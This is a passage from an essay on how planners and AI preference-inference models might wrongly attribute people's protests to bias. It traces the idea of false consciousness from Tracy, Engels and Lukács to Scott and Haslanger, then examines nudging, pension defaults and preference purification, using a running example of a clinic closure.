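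A model can also account for a possible bias and still leave the choice to the user. Zhu and colleagues simulate an assistant that suggests changes the user can refuse. They assume that resistance grows with the size of the change, partly because of research into status quo bias. In one illustration, the value of a change equals its size and the resistance is half the square of its size. The user accepts a change of size 1 in 62 per cent of cases, but accepts a change of size 3, which is worth more, in only 18 per cent. The planning office could likewise start by moving one service to the hospital for a year and let residents judge the result before proposing to move the rest.

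Neither company's rule about users settles what happens to people who never use the model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of authority in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. If the planning office asks a model to sort two thousand objections by the bias behind each one, the office is the user. The residents are considered only under the value OpenAI calls care, which includes attending to the circumstances of people affected by the work. A model could therefore fully respect the office's autonomy while helping it decide what the residents really want.

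## The charge of false consciousness

Political theorists were making claims about what whole classes of people really want long before a planning office could ask a language model the same about residents. They spoke of false consciousness when people's social position hid their real interests from them. The first targets of the charge were landowners and intellectuals, although people now associate it with workers who fail to rebel.

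### From landowners to workers

The word "ideology" originally named a cure for false consciousness. Roberts's *Ideology and Self-Emancipation* explains that the French philosopher Antoine Destutt de Tracy coined it in 1796 for a science of ideas that would teach people to trace their feelings to their sources. Tracy wrote that feelings rooted in illusion form "a false and blind consciousness" that leads people away from happiness. He was thinking particularly of wealthy landowners. His economics implied that the idle rich were useless, and he expected their vanity to stop them from accepting it.

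Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's longtime collaborator, used the phrase "false consciousness" in *Engels to Franz Mehring*, a letter of July 1893, to describe a "so-called thinker" who does not know his real motives and so imagines others. He meant people who write about law, religion or philosophy as if ideas developed by themselves. Engels thought economists' ideas had changed because the economy had, while such writers thought Adam Smith had defeated earlier economists by reasoning better. He joked that, if better reasoning were enough, two crusading kings could have introduced free trade and saved everyone five hundred years of misery.

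In the letter, Engels does not accuse workers of false consciousness, and he credits German workers with putting their country back at the front of history. A planning official would fit his definition better if he believed that medical data alone led him to recommend closing the clinic, when he was really responding to a budget cut.

Marxist parties later turned the charge on workers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) describes. Lenin claimed in 1902 that people must choose between bourgeois and socialist ideology, and that the slightest move away from socialist ideology strengthens bourgeois ideology. Marxists then came to equate the correct party line with class consciousness and any departure from it with false consciousness, so a worker who disagreed with the party had, by definition, misunderstood his own interests.

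### The thoughts of an ideal worker

The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács (1920), in *Class Consciousness*, developed a much more careful version. He starts with a typical position in the economy, such as that of someone who sells their labour for a wage, and derives interests from it. He then infers what people in that position would think and feel if they could fully assess their situation and interests, including their effects on society as a whole. These "imputed" thoughts make up the class's consciousness. They are "neither the sum nor the average" of what its members actually think, so nobody could discover them with a survey.

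Lukács takes an example from Marx that shows what workers might be missing. Suppose a factory worker needs five hours to produce goods worth her day's wage, but works for ten. On Marx's theory, she works the other five hours for nothing. But her employer pays her by the hour, so she seems to receive pay for all ten. Lukács attributes this illusion to the wage system rather than to any stupidity on her part, and he thinks her view is understandable and even justified given her position. He also warns against declaring a consciousness false without studying how it arose.

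His procedure resembles preference inference, since both work out what someone would want if certain obstacles were gone.

| | Lukács | Evans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A position in the economy | A record of one person's behaviour |
| Source of the interests or values | Marx's theory of that position | The values that best explain the behaviour |
| What the ideal version changes | The person fully grasps their situation and society | The person no longer discounts the future |
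| Explanation of the gap between ideal and actual | The limited view from that position | Ignorance, temptation or random error |
| Whose thoughts result | A typical member of the class | The person observed |

The most important difference is where the interests come from. Evans and colleagues let behaviour change their estimate of what a person values, so Alice would have looked like a donut lover if she had gone to the nearer shop. Lukács fixes the interests in advance, whatever workers do. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a critic can always do this in principle, because for any set of interests and any behaviour, some planner connects the two. The critic can say that workers who strike have grasped their interests, and that something has hidden those interests from workers who vote for a conservative. An office follows Lukács's procedure if it takes it as given that residents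 want the best medical outcomes and counts every protest as a failure to see this.

*Reification of Consciousness* compares imputed consciousness with the sociologist Max Weber's ideal types, simplified models of why groups act as they do. An ideal type is harmless as a standard of comparison but becomes dangerous when an organisation acts on behalf of the ideal workers against the actual ones. In 1967 Lukács himself wrote that, on his earlier account, it would have taken a miracle for imputed consciousness to turn into revolutionary practice.

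### Needs that are not one's own

Other theorists extended the charge from beliefs to desires. In *One-Dimensional Man*, the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1964) calls a need false if particular social interests have imposed it on people to keep them down. He says such needs perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". They include most of people's needs to relax, have fun and buy what advertisements recommend. People may sincerely identify with a false need and feel wonderful when they satisfy it. Marcuse thinks only vital needs, such as food, clothing and housing, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

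Marcuse holds that individuals must ultimately decide for themselves which needs are false, but only once they are free to give their own answer, and he does not think they are free while society manipulates them. He also denies that anyone else may decide for them, and calls any tribunal that claimed this right reprehensible. These positions are hard to combine because they leave nobody in a position to judge for the time being. Marcuse leaves open how people in this state could create the conditions of their own freedom.

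A critic could use the first part of this answer to put off listening indefinitely, since some influence always remains. The second part rules out the planning office's wish to override a protest in favour of a purified preference, the one residents would supposedly have without errors of reasoning. By overriding the protest, the office would claim the authority that Marcuse denied to every tribunal.

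Marcuse also wrote that when technology seems to serve everyone's interests, a refusal to go along "appears neurotic and impotent". He saw this appearance as a sign of how deeply society controls people. A decision-maker looking for bias could instead treat it as evidence against the objectors.

### Content, function and origin

The philosopher Raymond Geuss studied the Frankfurt School, the group of German thinkers that included Marcuse. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes his summary of their position that critics of an ideology must show that it is a delusion, not just call it nasty or immoral. In a text reprinted in Eagleton's *Ideology* (1994), Geuss distinguishes three grounds for calling a way of thinking false: its content, its function and its origin.

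A criticism of content is that people believe something untrue or mistake one sort of claim for another. They may think a social arrangement is a fact of nature, or that what benefits one group benefits everyone. They may also fail to notice that a belief is self-fulfilling. For example, an office might believe few people want the clinic, shorten its opening hours, and then cite the fall in attendance as proof.

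To criticize a way of thinking for its function is to claim that it helps keep an unjust arrangement going. Geuss shows that this is harder to establish than it looks. The belief that a government is ruthless and resistance is futile helps the government stay in power, but it may be accurate, and it hardly makes the government look legitimate. Every society also frustrates some of its members' wishes. So a critic who has shown that a belief supports the powerful still has to show that their power is illegitimate, or greater than the society needs.

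A criticism of origin is a claim that people acquired a belief in a bad way. The standard reply is that this commits the genetic fallacy, because a belief with a disreputable history can still be true. Geuss imagines someone who cultivates a good habit out of vanity. The habit may still be the right one to have, despite the poor motive. He thinks origins might matter in the special case where people hold a belief only for a motive they could not admit to. If they had to recognise the motive, they would see that they had no reason to keep the belief.

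A cognitive-bias model mainly concerns origin, because it locates the fault in the planner. It also concerns content when it includes false beliefs, like those of the man who set out for a closed noodle shop. It doesn't concern function, since status quo bias is the same bias whether it helps or hinders the powerful. The genetic fallacy is therefore the one to watch for when an office says that bias produced a protest.

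Geuss's special case fits some biases better than others. Someone who gets the Linda puzzle wrong may have no reason left for their answer once they see the probability rule. A resident who learns that people tend to overweight losses can reply that the bus still takes forty minutes. Opponents of the closure should be equally careful. They may be right that the bias model suits the office, but that criticizes the model's function and does not show that the model is wrong.

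### Explaining silence and explaining protest

In *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, Rosen quotes the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich as saying that we need to explain why most hungry people don't steal and most exploited people don't strike, not why some do. The classical explanation, the charge of false consciousness, is that these people accept the rule of those who exploit them because society itself produces beliefs that make them accept it.

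Anyone who explains a protest with a bias model reverses Reich's question, taking acceptance as normal and looking for whatever made people object. Reich would not have been puzzled by residents who march to keep their doctor, since they are defending an obvious interest. The office is puzzled only because it has already concluded that losing the doctor is good for them.

The two charges have different rival explanations. People may submit because they are afraid or because they cannot organise. Rosen compares them to hostages held by a single gunman. Together they could overpower him, and each may know it, but they have no way to agree on when to act.

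The same thing can happen in a factory where everyone sees their interests clearly. Suppose a worker gains 5 from joining a strike that succeeds, loses 10 from joining one that fails, and gets 0 if she keeps working. Joining makes sense only if she thinks the chance of success is above two in three. If every worker thinks it is one in two, nobody strikes, although all of them would welcome a successful strike. A preference-inference model that used their daily attendance but did not account for what they expected of one another would infer that they were content.

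In one such dispute, the Hungarian Marxist Ervin Szabó argued that the German peasants' revolt of 1525 failed because the princes crushed it by force. Lukács replied that the deepest reason was the peasants' class consciousness. He said even a casual student of the military history could see this, but he gave no details that would help a reader choose between the two explanations.

Fear and poor organisation are less useful for explaining why people do protest. The alternatives to bias are then harms, values and false beliefs, which an office can easily overlook. Rosen considers it far too quick to argue that because capitalist societies oppress their members and the members accept those societies, the members must suffer from false consciousness. An office can argue in the same way that because the closure is good for residents and residents oppose it, they must be biased. This conclusion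 does not follow, even if the closure is good for residents and they do oppose it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related circular argument. Often the only evidence that oppressed people believe in their own subordination is that they don't openly revolt, which is what the belief was meant to explain. An office makes the same circular argument when its only evidence of bias is the protest that the bias is supposed to explain.

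The two charges also differ in what the accuser does next. Revolutionaries who think workers are deluded still need them to strike and so have to persuade them. An office with the power to close a clinic needs nothing from the residents, so once it has attributed their protest to bias, it can close the clinic without speaking to them again.

### The same charge from opposite sides

The campaign for women's right to vote shows how both sides of a dispute can make the charge. Many women organised against the campaign. In 1889 the British novelist Mary Ward and 103 other women signed a public appeal against female suffrage, and in 1911 American women set up a national association to oppose it. Supporters of the vote could easily say that these women had been brought up to think themselves unfit for politics and had mistaken the effects of that upbringing for their nature. In Geuss's terms, the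 supporters would be criticising both the content of the belief and its origin.

The charge fits some of these women badly. The sociologist Susan Marshall argued in *Splintered Sisterhood* (1997) that the leaders of the American opposition were mostly wealthy women protecting real advantages. They had influence through their families, charities and social connections, and a vote for every woman would have reduced it. If Marshall is right, they understood their own position well. Their opponents could still make the moral criticism that they were wrong to put their own advantages ahead of other women's rights.

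Opponents of the vote also appealed to delusion, claiming that a noisy minority of agitators was misleading ordinary women, who were content. In a 1912 letter to The Times, the physician Almroth Wright went further and attributed militant campaigning to mental disorder. In 1895 Massachusetts held a non-binding referendum on letting women vote in local elections, and allowed women to take part. About 23,000 did, and about 96 per cent of them voted yes. Opponents had encouraged women to stay at home, and afterwards they cited the many who had not voted as proof that women did not want the vote. A suffragist could have attributed the same abstention to false consciousness, or to the referendum being non-binding.

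Later events give the suffragists some support. Once women had the vote, the organised opposition faded, and no large movement of women asked to give it up. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people get used to what they have. Status quo bias could help explain both why some women opposed the vote beforehand and why so few objected afterwards.

East Germany in 1953 shows what can happen when a revolutionary party holds power and no longer has to persuade anyone. In May the government ordered workers to produce at least 10 per cent more for the same pay. On 16 June building workers in East Berlin went on strike, and by the next day protests had spread to hundreds of towns. Soviet troops put them down. The ruling party, which claimed to represent the working class, called the uprising an attempted fascist coup in which Western agents had misled the workers.

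The claim about outside influence had some basis, because an American-run radio station in West Berlin had broadcast news of the strike and its demands. But people mainly learned from the broadcasts that others were ready to act, which solves the problem of Rosen's hostages. The broadcasts did not create the grievance, which the government had in effect admitted was real when it withdrew the new work quotas on the first day of the strike.

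A few days later the party's central committee declared that if masses of workers did not understand the party, the party was to blame. This shifted the blame away from the workers but still treated the dispute as a misunderstanding, even though the workers had understood very well that they would be working harder for the same money.

### What entitles the critic to know better

Anyone who accuses people of false consciousness claims to know something about their interests that they do not know themselves. Lukács thought this was possible because Marxist theory expressed the point of view of the working class, whose interests were ultimately those of humanity and which could therefore see society as a whole. Rosen asks what authority the critic still has for those who no longer believe this.

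Rosen replies that critics do not need a privileged position, though they may be wrong. People regularly decide that they were wrong to think or feel something. A man may look back on ten years of gambling and conclude that he was deceiving himself about his chances. If such judgements make sense about oneself, Rosen sees no reason in principle why they cannot be true of others, as long as the critic accepts an obligation to justify them. The objection from authority therefore does not defeat the charge, but it puts the burden of proof on the accuser, who has to say what the error is and how they know.

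Rosen is much more critical of the claim that society produces whatever beliefs it needs to survive. Biologists can say that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them survive, and they can explain how this happened, since giraffes with longer necks reached more leaves and had more offspring. Rosen finds no comparable mechanism by which a society would select the beliefs that preserve it. Rulers may well come to believe what suits them, but the theory also needs to explain why the people who lose out would share those beliefs.

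Bias models are better supported on this point. They do not depend on the claim that society needs people to be biased, and experiments such as the one with the mugs and chocolate bars give evidence of a tendency independently of any particular protest. An office can therefore cite these experiments without relying on its own opinion of the closure, although they do not show that the bias explains this protest.

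### Public consent and private dissent

The charge of false consciousness assumes that people who appear to accept their situation really do. The American political scientist James Scott spent much of his career collecting evidence that they often don't. In the late 1970s he lived in a rice-growing village in Malaysia where combine harvesters had replaced much of the poor villagers' labor. The poor were usually polite in front of rich farmers, but among themselves they called the rich stingy and arrogant, and some of them deliberately worked slowly, stole rice or damaged the machines. A landowner who judged by what people said to his face would have thought them far more content than they were.

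In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott retells a story from an American plantation. Aggy, an enslaved cook, said nothing while her master beat her daughter. As soon as he left, she turned to a white governess from the North and described in furious detail the day of judgement she expected to fall on white people. The governess had known her as quiet and deferential. Scott calls what people say in front of the powerful the "public transcript" and what they say elsewhere the "hidden transcript".

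Scott also distinguishes a strong version of the charge, in which subordinate people believe that the social order is just, from a weak version, in which they merely think that it is inevitable. He considers the strong version mostly untenable and has doubts about the weak one too, since people in many rigid societies have imagined the order turned upside down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the biblical line that the last shall be first. People need no special education to think of this, because it only reverses the existing ranking.

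Scott's evidence shows that public behaviour is a poor guide to what people accept when candour is dangerous. A computer that infers preferences from behaviour under such conditions will learn what is safe for people to do. But the evidence does not show that nobody believes in an order that harms them. People can grumble about a mean landlord and still think there ought to be landlords, and they perform for their friends as well as for their masters.

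The economist Timur Kuran calls the general phenomenon preference falsification, and it can also make a protest appear to have more support than it does. A resident may sign the petition because the neighbour holding it is watching. An office that suspects this can run a survey in which nobody learns how anyone else answered. If support for the clinic is much lower in the survey, social pressure explains part of the protest. If support holds up, the office can rule out that explanation.

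### Agreement from the people concerned

One reply to the problem of authority is to let the people concerned have the last word. The London Review of Books' *ideal speech* quotes the beginning of Geuss's book on the Frankfurt School, which describes critical theories as "aimed at producing enlightenment in the agents who hold them". Such theories are meant to enable people to work out their own true interests. So if a critic tells workers that they suffer from false consciousness, those workers must be able to confirm the claim. If they consider it freely and still reject it, their rejection counts against it.

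The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tried to define "freely" in this sense. Roughly, everyone affected must be able to take part in the discussion, question any statement and propose alternatives, and nobody may use threats or deception. A belief is suspect if people could not keep holding it under these conditions. For example, if tenants believe that their landlord's privileges are fair, and believe it only because he punishes anyone who discusses them, open discussion should weaken the belief.

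Real discussions never fully meet these conditions, so critics may be tempted to work out for themselves what people would agree to under them. That brings back Lukács's problem, because the critics are then imputing agreement to people. People's actual agreement, even in imperfect conditions, is worth more than a theorist's prediction of it.

Critics can also abuse the test by counting every yes as insight and every no as a further symptom, so that any answer confirms what they already thought. They should say in advance what answer would change their minds. For example, before a consultation, an office could commit to dropping the charge of bias if most residents still objected after reading an accurate account of the hospital's services and of the suspected bias. It could still close the clinic on other grounds.

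The American philosopher Sally Haslanger has defended a more practical route, which feminists of the 1960s and 1970s called consciousness raising. Women met in small groups to compare their experiences. A woman who felt exhausted and thought she was bad at managing a home might hear ten others describe the same exhaustion. The way families divided the work then became a more likely explanation than her own incompetence. On Haslanger's account, such a group begins with a complaint its members may find hard to put into words. The group has to look for a social explanation and test it against other evidence before the complaint becomes a justified criticism.

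Through this process, people can discover false consciousness in themselves. Participants also investigate unclear objections, which a decision-maker with a bias model might discount for being unclear. However, the women who joined were not a random sample, and members of a group can talk each other into a mistake, so Haslanger's requirement that the group test its conclusions is important. Haslanger also asks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, how "we all become agents of injustice", which puts the critic under examination too.

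### Whether the disadvantaged defend the system more

If Scott is right, theorists need to explain why oppressed people would sincerely adopt beliefs that harm them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several proposals and finds problems with each. Schools and newspapers may spread the views of the powerful, but poor people tend to spend less time in education, see less of the elite media and trust experts less, so these channels should influence better-off people most. Another proposal is that people generalise from what they know, so a serf who depends on his lord for protection might conclude that a society without lords would be a disaster. However, the examples of this mistake come mostly from academics, some of whom simply assumed that serfs thought this way.

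People may also stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. This can be sensible, and one way to test how deep the change goes is to see what people do when the thing becomes available. Ten years after the clinic closed, residents might say they never needed one. If they rushed to register when offered its reopening, their contentment had been mostly resignation.

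Psychologists have tried to measure the tendency. In 1994 John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji used the term false consciousness when they proposed system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to see existing social arrangements as fair and necessary, sometimes at their own expense. In 2003 Jost and three colleagues tested a bold form of the theory. It holds that people feel discomfort when they suffer under a system they believe is unjust, and that they can relieve it by deciding the system is fair. The people who suffer most would therefore have the strongest motive to defend the system.

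They found some support in American surveys. Low-income respondents were more likely than high-income respondents to say that large pay differences are necessary to make people work hard. Low-income Latinos trusted government officials more than richer Latinos did.

Mark Brandt tested the same prediction on a much larger sample in *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* (2013). He combined two long-running American surveys with the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, to get data on 151,794 people. He compared how much groups that differed in status, for example by income or education, trusted the government and other institutions. On average, disadvantaged groups trusted them either less than advantaged groups did or about the same. Brandt also checked whether the predicted pattern appeared in more unequal countries or in those with more civil liberties, and found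 no consistent evidence that it did. He concluded that the effect was not robust.

Later results have mostly been similar, with an exception. Luca Caricati's 2017 analysis of 36 countries found that people of lower status generally considered the distribution of income less fair. In China, Wenqi Li and colleagues (2020) found that people with lower incomes and less education defended the system more, as Jost's theory predicts, but people who felt that they ranked low defended it less. Some of the first group may not have seen how badly off they were, which would be close to the classical idea of false consciousness. Others may have compared their lives with their parents' and had good reason to be pleased.

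Brandt's test counts against the claim that the worst-off defend the system most. It is compatible with a weaker claim, that some disadvantaged people defend the system against their own interests, even if the rich defend it more. Surveys cannot easily establish this weaker claim, because someone who reports trusting the government may have a decent government, or may be afraid to tell an interviewer that they distrust a bad one. These studies are also about why people support existing arrangements, so they provide no evidence that people who protest against a change are deluded.

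The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds better evidence that the powerful deceive themselves. People who depend on a ruler tend to say what the ruler wants to hear, so rulers can misjudge their own popularity and underestimate the opposition. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaveholders never learned to reason well about their own affairs because nobody around them could speak frankly. A planning office has far less power than a slaveholder, but its staff also depend on their superiors. If those who doubt the closure keep quiet to protect their careers, the head of the office may sincerely believe that everyone who understands the plan supports it.

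## Nudging and the preferences people are supposed to have underneath

Economists who draw on psychology often make a milder version of the claim that people misjudge their own interests. They blame inattention, bad arithmetic and weak willpower instead of social position. Many of them prefer to steer people towards what a planner thinks they want for themselves, while leaving them free to choose otherwise. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this libertarian paternalism. A nudge is a change that steers people in this way, such as putting the fruit before the cakes in a cafeteria.

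### The argument and the pension default

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, start from the claim that people often choose badly. They add that somebody usually has to arrange the options, and that the arrangement affects what people choose. A cafeteria director, for example, has to put some dish at the front. She could arrange the food at random, or in the way most likely to make her customers obese, but hardly anyone would recommend either, so she might as well arrange it to do them good. She coerces nobody, as long as anyone who wants cake can easily get it. Sunstein and Thaler explain in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003) that the most cautious form of the approach imposes only "trivial costs" on people who want something else.

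Thaler and Sunstein have described the goal of nudging in different ways. In 2003 they wanted to measure people's welfare as objectively as possible. Their 2008 book *Nudge* aims to make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (Sugden, 2016) quotes their assurance that the preferences of "some bureaucrat" do not count. The two goals conflict when someone knows how cake affects his health and thinks eating it is worthwhile.

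Thaler and Sunstein's standard example is the American workplace savings plan, or 401(k), to which employers often contribute. Traditionally, workers had to fill in a form to join. Under automatic enrolment, they join unless they decline. In one study that Thaler and Sunstein cite, this change raised initial enrolment from 49 to 86 per cent. If the workers under the two rules were alike, and no one would fill in the form to join but decline automatic enrolment, then 49 in 100 would join under either rule, 14 would stay out under either, and 37 would follow the default.

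Those 37 workers support the premise that the employer cannot avoid influencing people. The traditional rule is also a default. An employer could require everyone to choose, but Thaler and Sunstein reply that this is another arrangement, and that many workers would rather not have to choose. Requiring a choice also produces an enrolment rate between those of the other two rules. The employer must pick some rule, but it could do so by following its own view of what is good for workers or by adopting whatever most of them would choose if asked. Thaler and Sunstein suggest the second as one possible method, but they warn that the majority's answer may itself depend on the starting point.

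The pension case gives less direct support to the premise that people err. The 37 make a mistake under the traditional rule only if they would rather save. In companies that add money, most workers eventually join under that rule, which suggests that many had been putting it off. Thaler and Sunstein also note that very few automatically enrolled workers leave, and they propose a low number of opt-outs as a rough sign that a default is good for people. This is weaker evidence because they explain the power of defaults partly by inertia, which would also keep people in a bad plan.

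Another study they cite tests for error more directly, by having workers judge the outcomes themselves. The workers compared the retirement incomes they could expect from three unlabelled portfolios, including their own and the median choice of their colleagues. Only 20 per cent preferred their own to the median.

Whether automatic enrolment makes people better off depends partly on how much more they save. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) found a smaller effect than earlier research had suggested, because workers often change jobs before their employer's contributions fully belong to them, and withdraw much of their savings when they leave. In a summary of an earlier version, Laibson and Beshears (2024) put the long-run increase in saving at 0.6 per cent of income. Defaults that raise contributions over time added only 0.2 per cent, and only 39 per cent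 of the workers concerned went through with the first increase, which suggests that some defaults are easy to escape. In *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, the economist Alicia Munnell interprets the researchers as believing that these policies still help and do little harm. American law now requires automatic enrolment in most plans set up after 2022, according to NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, but workers can still opt out.

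Few people object to a pension default that is easy to leave, but it can hurt someone who needs all of this month's wage for rent and never notices the deduction. Thaler and Sunstein accept that workers short of cash may lose from it, but they guess that the gains to others are larger.

### A rational agent inside a faulty shell

If people's choices depend on how the options are arranged, a planner who wants to follow people's own judgement has to decide which choice expresses it. *Nudge* describes bad decisions as those that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The planner therefore has to work out what people would have chosen under those conditions, a process the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification.

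Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences that do not depend on how the options are presented, but because of the shell it gets poor information, its calculations contain mistakes and its decisions are not carried out. Although nobody thinks people are literally built like this, Infante and colleagues argue that purification works only if people have a hidden capacity to form such preferences, and they find no psychological evidence for one.

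In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had been given a mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Psychologists can explain the gap by saying that losses feel larger than equal gains, but that does not establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

Residents who face the loss of a clinic are in the same position as the sellers in the mug experiment. If the planning office treats loss aversion as pure error and corrects for a gap of this size, it will value the clinic at about 44 per cent of what residents say it is worth. The experiment alone can't justify that correction. The office would need separate evidence that residents endorse the lower figure after thinking it over.

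In another example, Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent in the cafeteria. Infante and colleagues imagine a SuperReasoner who is just like Joe except for having the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer, the self-control of Gandhi and all published information. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice reveals what Joe really prefers.

SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still have no reason that settles how to weigh health against enjoyment. He has the same feelings as Joe, so he is drawn to whichever item is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he takes it. Joe might therefore still choose according to the display even if every error in his reasoning were removed.

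Psychologists can explain Joe's behaviour without any inner agent. A prominent display draws his attention to an item, and he then gives more weight to what he likes about it. The same process leads him to fruit on some days and cake on others, so calling one of the choices correct adds nothing to the explanation. Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one, but the reflective system need not be an inner agent with a complete set of preferences of its own. Infante and colleagues point out that it evolved later and may mainly help the automatic system with hard problems.

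They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two companies sell identical electricity at different prices, a customer who pays more is making a mistake by almost everyone's standard. Arguments about the clinic include both kinds of case. A resident who is wrong about the journey time is like the customer who overpays. A resident who weighs a nearby doctor against better equipment further away is like Joe, and the office has nothing like a price list to check her choice against.

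### Regret, coherence and vague desires

In *On the Econ within* (2016), Hausman disputes the criticism. As Infante and colleagues report in their reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), he imagines that Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can then conclude that Joe would really prefer the fruit, without supposing an inner agent who has already weighed everything.

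Infante and colleagues answer that Joe may also care about small pleasures and think that life should include some spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might have regretted the fruit if he had reached the counter with too little money for cake. The real Joe makes both judgements, and Hausman has to explain why the one at the mirror has more authority.

Hausman's case is stronger when a person's regret does not depend on the setting. A smoker who wants to quit may say so in the morning, at her doctor's office and while she is lighting a cigarette. Her consistency is good evidence that smoking conflicts with something she values, whether or not she has an inner rational agent. The objection from Infante and colleagues applies best to people whose regrets change with the setting, as their choices do.

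Another defence of purification uses structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how they arose. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this requires him to choose fruit, and knows the choice is up to him, but does not intend to choose it. His attitudes conflict, and his purified preferences are those he would have after the smallest change that made all his attitudes coherent. A planner can apply this definition without claiming that a coherent Joe already exists inside the real one.

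However, Joe could become coherent either by choosing the fruit or by relaxing his intention to stay healthy. If the two changes are equally small, the definition does not determine which to make. Defenders must also explain why the preferences Joe would have in other circumstances matter to the actual Joe. They can reply that coherent preferences are better evidence of what is good for him, even if satisfying a preference is not good in itself. The same difficulty arises with residents who want the best treatment and the local clinic but cannot have both. An office could make their wishes coherent by dropping either one, and it would probably be tempted to drop the wish for the local clinic.

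Some philosophers accept that even a true preference can depend on context. They conclude that inconsistent choices do not by themselves establish an error, so a planner has to find out why a choice varies before correcting it. For example, a man can want soup in January and salad in July without being confused. But if he picks a pension fund because it comes first on the list, he probably has made a mistake, since he does not care about the order of the list.

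Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, presents a dilemma for anyone who wants to replace actual choices with purified preferences. If purified preferences are real states of mind, then people who choose inconsistently must always be acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only what people would want in ideal conditions, they may be irrelevant to what people want now. A person might have no wish to read if she already knew everything published, but it does not follow that she has no interest in reading today.

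Thoma defends a more modest method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. The planner accepts a person's choice unless the person misunderstood the options, given the information they had, and would otherwise have chosen differently. The planner then counts one option as better for a person only if that person never chooses the other when both are available. If the choice varies with the context, the planner does not rank the two. Thoma attributes this variation to people's desires about features of the options, such as taste, cost and distance, which can be too vague to produce a single ranking.

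A planner using this method need not claim to know whether Joe really prefers cake or fruit. But nudges work only on people whose choices depend on context, so the method will often give no guidance where a planner most wants it. It would not show whether the 37 workers are better off in the pension plan unless the planner could show that they had misunderstood it. Thoma also worries that correcting a mistake about how to reach a goal is still paternalism, and that someone who defers to people's mistaken goals needs a reason not to defer to their mistaken methods as well.

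### Judgements before and after the nudge

Even if planners use only people's actual judgements, they have to decide whether to ask before or after the nudge. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, gives the example of Edna, a professor who thinks that joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but has never got round to it. The university enrols her automatically, and she is glad. She would also have approved beforehand, so in her case the timing makes no difference.

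Mary's case is harder because she is equally happy with whichever health plan her employer enrols her in, whether it is cheap with limited cover or expensive with better cover, and does not want to switch. Sunstein accepts that a planner cannot use her judgement to choose between the two defaults. He would look for direct evidence about her welfare, or find out what well-informed people pick when they have to choose actively. He thinks her judgement still limits the planner, because it rules out any plan she would dislike once she had it.

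Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, replies that there may be no single judgement afterwards either. He uses another of Sunstein's characters, Thomas, who is unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor stresses the benefits, and Thomas agrees. Shortly before the operation, he reads a website that stresses the risks and wishes he had refused. The doctor put Thomas in a context where the operation looked better, without giving him a new, settled preference, and the website put him in a different context. His judgement cannot be used to decide which context is right, because it changes with the context.

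Sugden is right about people like Thomas and Sunstein is right about people like Edna, so it matters how common each kind is. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70 per cent said they had an issue of self-control. Sugden objects that the question covered every area of life and any problem, however small. It also began by telling respondents that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count the people who use devices to restrict their own choices. At one British betting company with 2.7 million online users, customers locked about 3,000 accounts a week with a "panic button". Even if no account was locked twice, that is only about 6 per cent of users a year.

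A savings scheme called Save More Tomorrow gives the other side some support. Workers agree in advance to save more whenever they get a pay rise. Thaler and Sunstein report that in the first company to use it, those who joined raised their saving from 3.5 to 11.6 per cent of pay in just over two years, and few dropped out. Because these workers had signed up, the planner did not have to guess whether they wanted help. They may differ from workers who never signed up.

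The office might argue that residents will be happy with the hospital once they are used to it, but they might be equally happy in ten years if the clinic stayed open. In that case they are like Mary, and their future contentment is no reason to prefer the closure.

### The same model in a computer

Purification and preference inference divide a person in much the same way. The inner agent's preferences correspond to the reward function, and the shell to the faults in the planner. Infante and colleagues discuss a purification method that closely resembles preference inference. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical medical gambles. The doctor fits a model that includes loss aversion and a tendency to distort probabilities, sets both to the values an unbiased person would have, and acts on the preferences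 that remain. Evans and colleagues similarly removed the effect of discounting from the preferences they inferred.

Infante and colleagues test the doctor's method on a well-known puzzle. Many people would take $500,000 for certain over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. These preferences conflict under the standard theory of rational choice under risk, because the two options in each pair give the same result with 89 per cent probability, and the remaining 11 per cent presents the same choice in both pairs.

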